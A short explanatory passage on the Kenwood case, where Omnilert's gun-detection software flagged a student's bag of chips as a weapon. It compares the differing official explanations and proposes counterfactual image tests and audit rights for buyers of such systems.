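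The Kenwood case shows that accounts of a detection can each sound plausible yet agree only in part. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) reports that Omnilert's spokesperson attributed the detection to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and had not detected the bag as a threat. The school system says that all alerts are based on objects.

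Omnilert could test them by editing the image to paint out the bag, change its colours or move the hand, then running the detector on each version. But the company declined to share the image with The Banner, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot run these tests. A school system or railway that buys such software could ask for the right to run them on its own false alerts. It could also ask how many true and false alerts reviewers accept with the explanations switched on and with them switched off.
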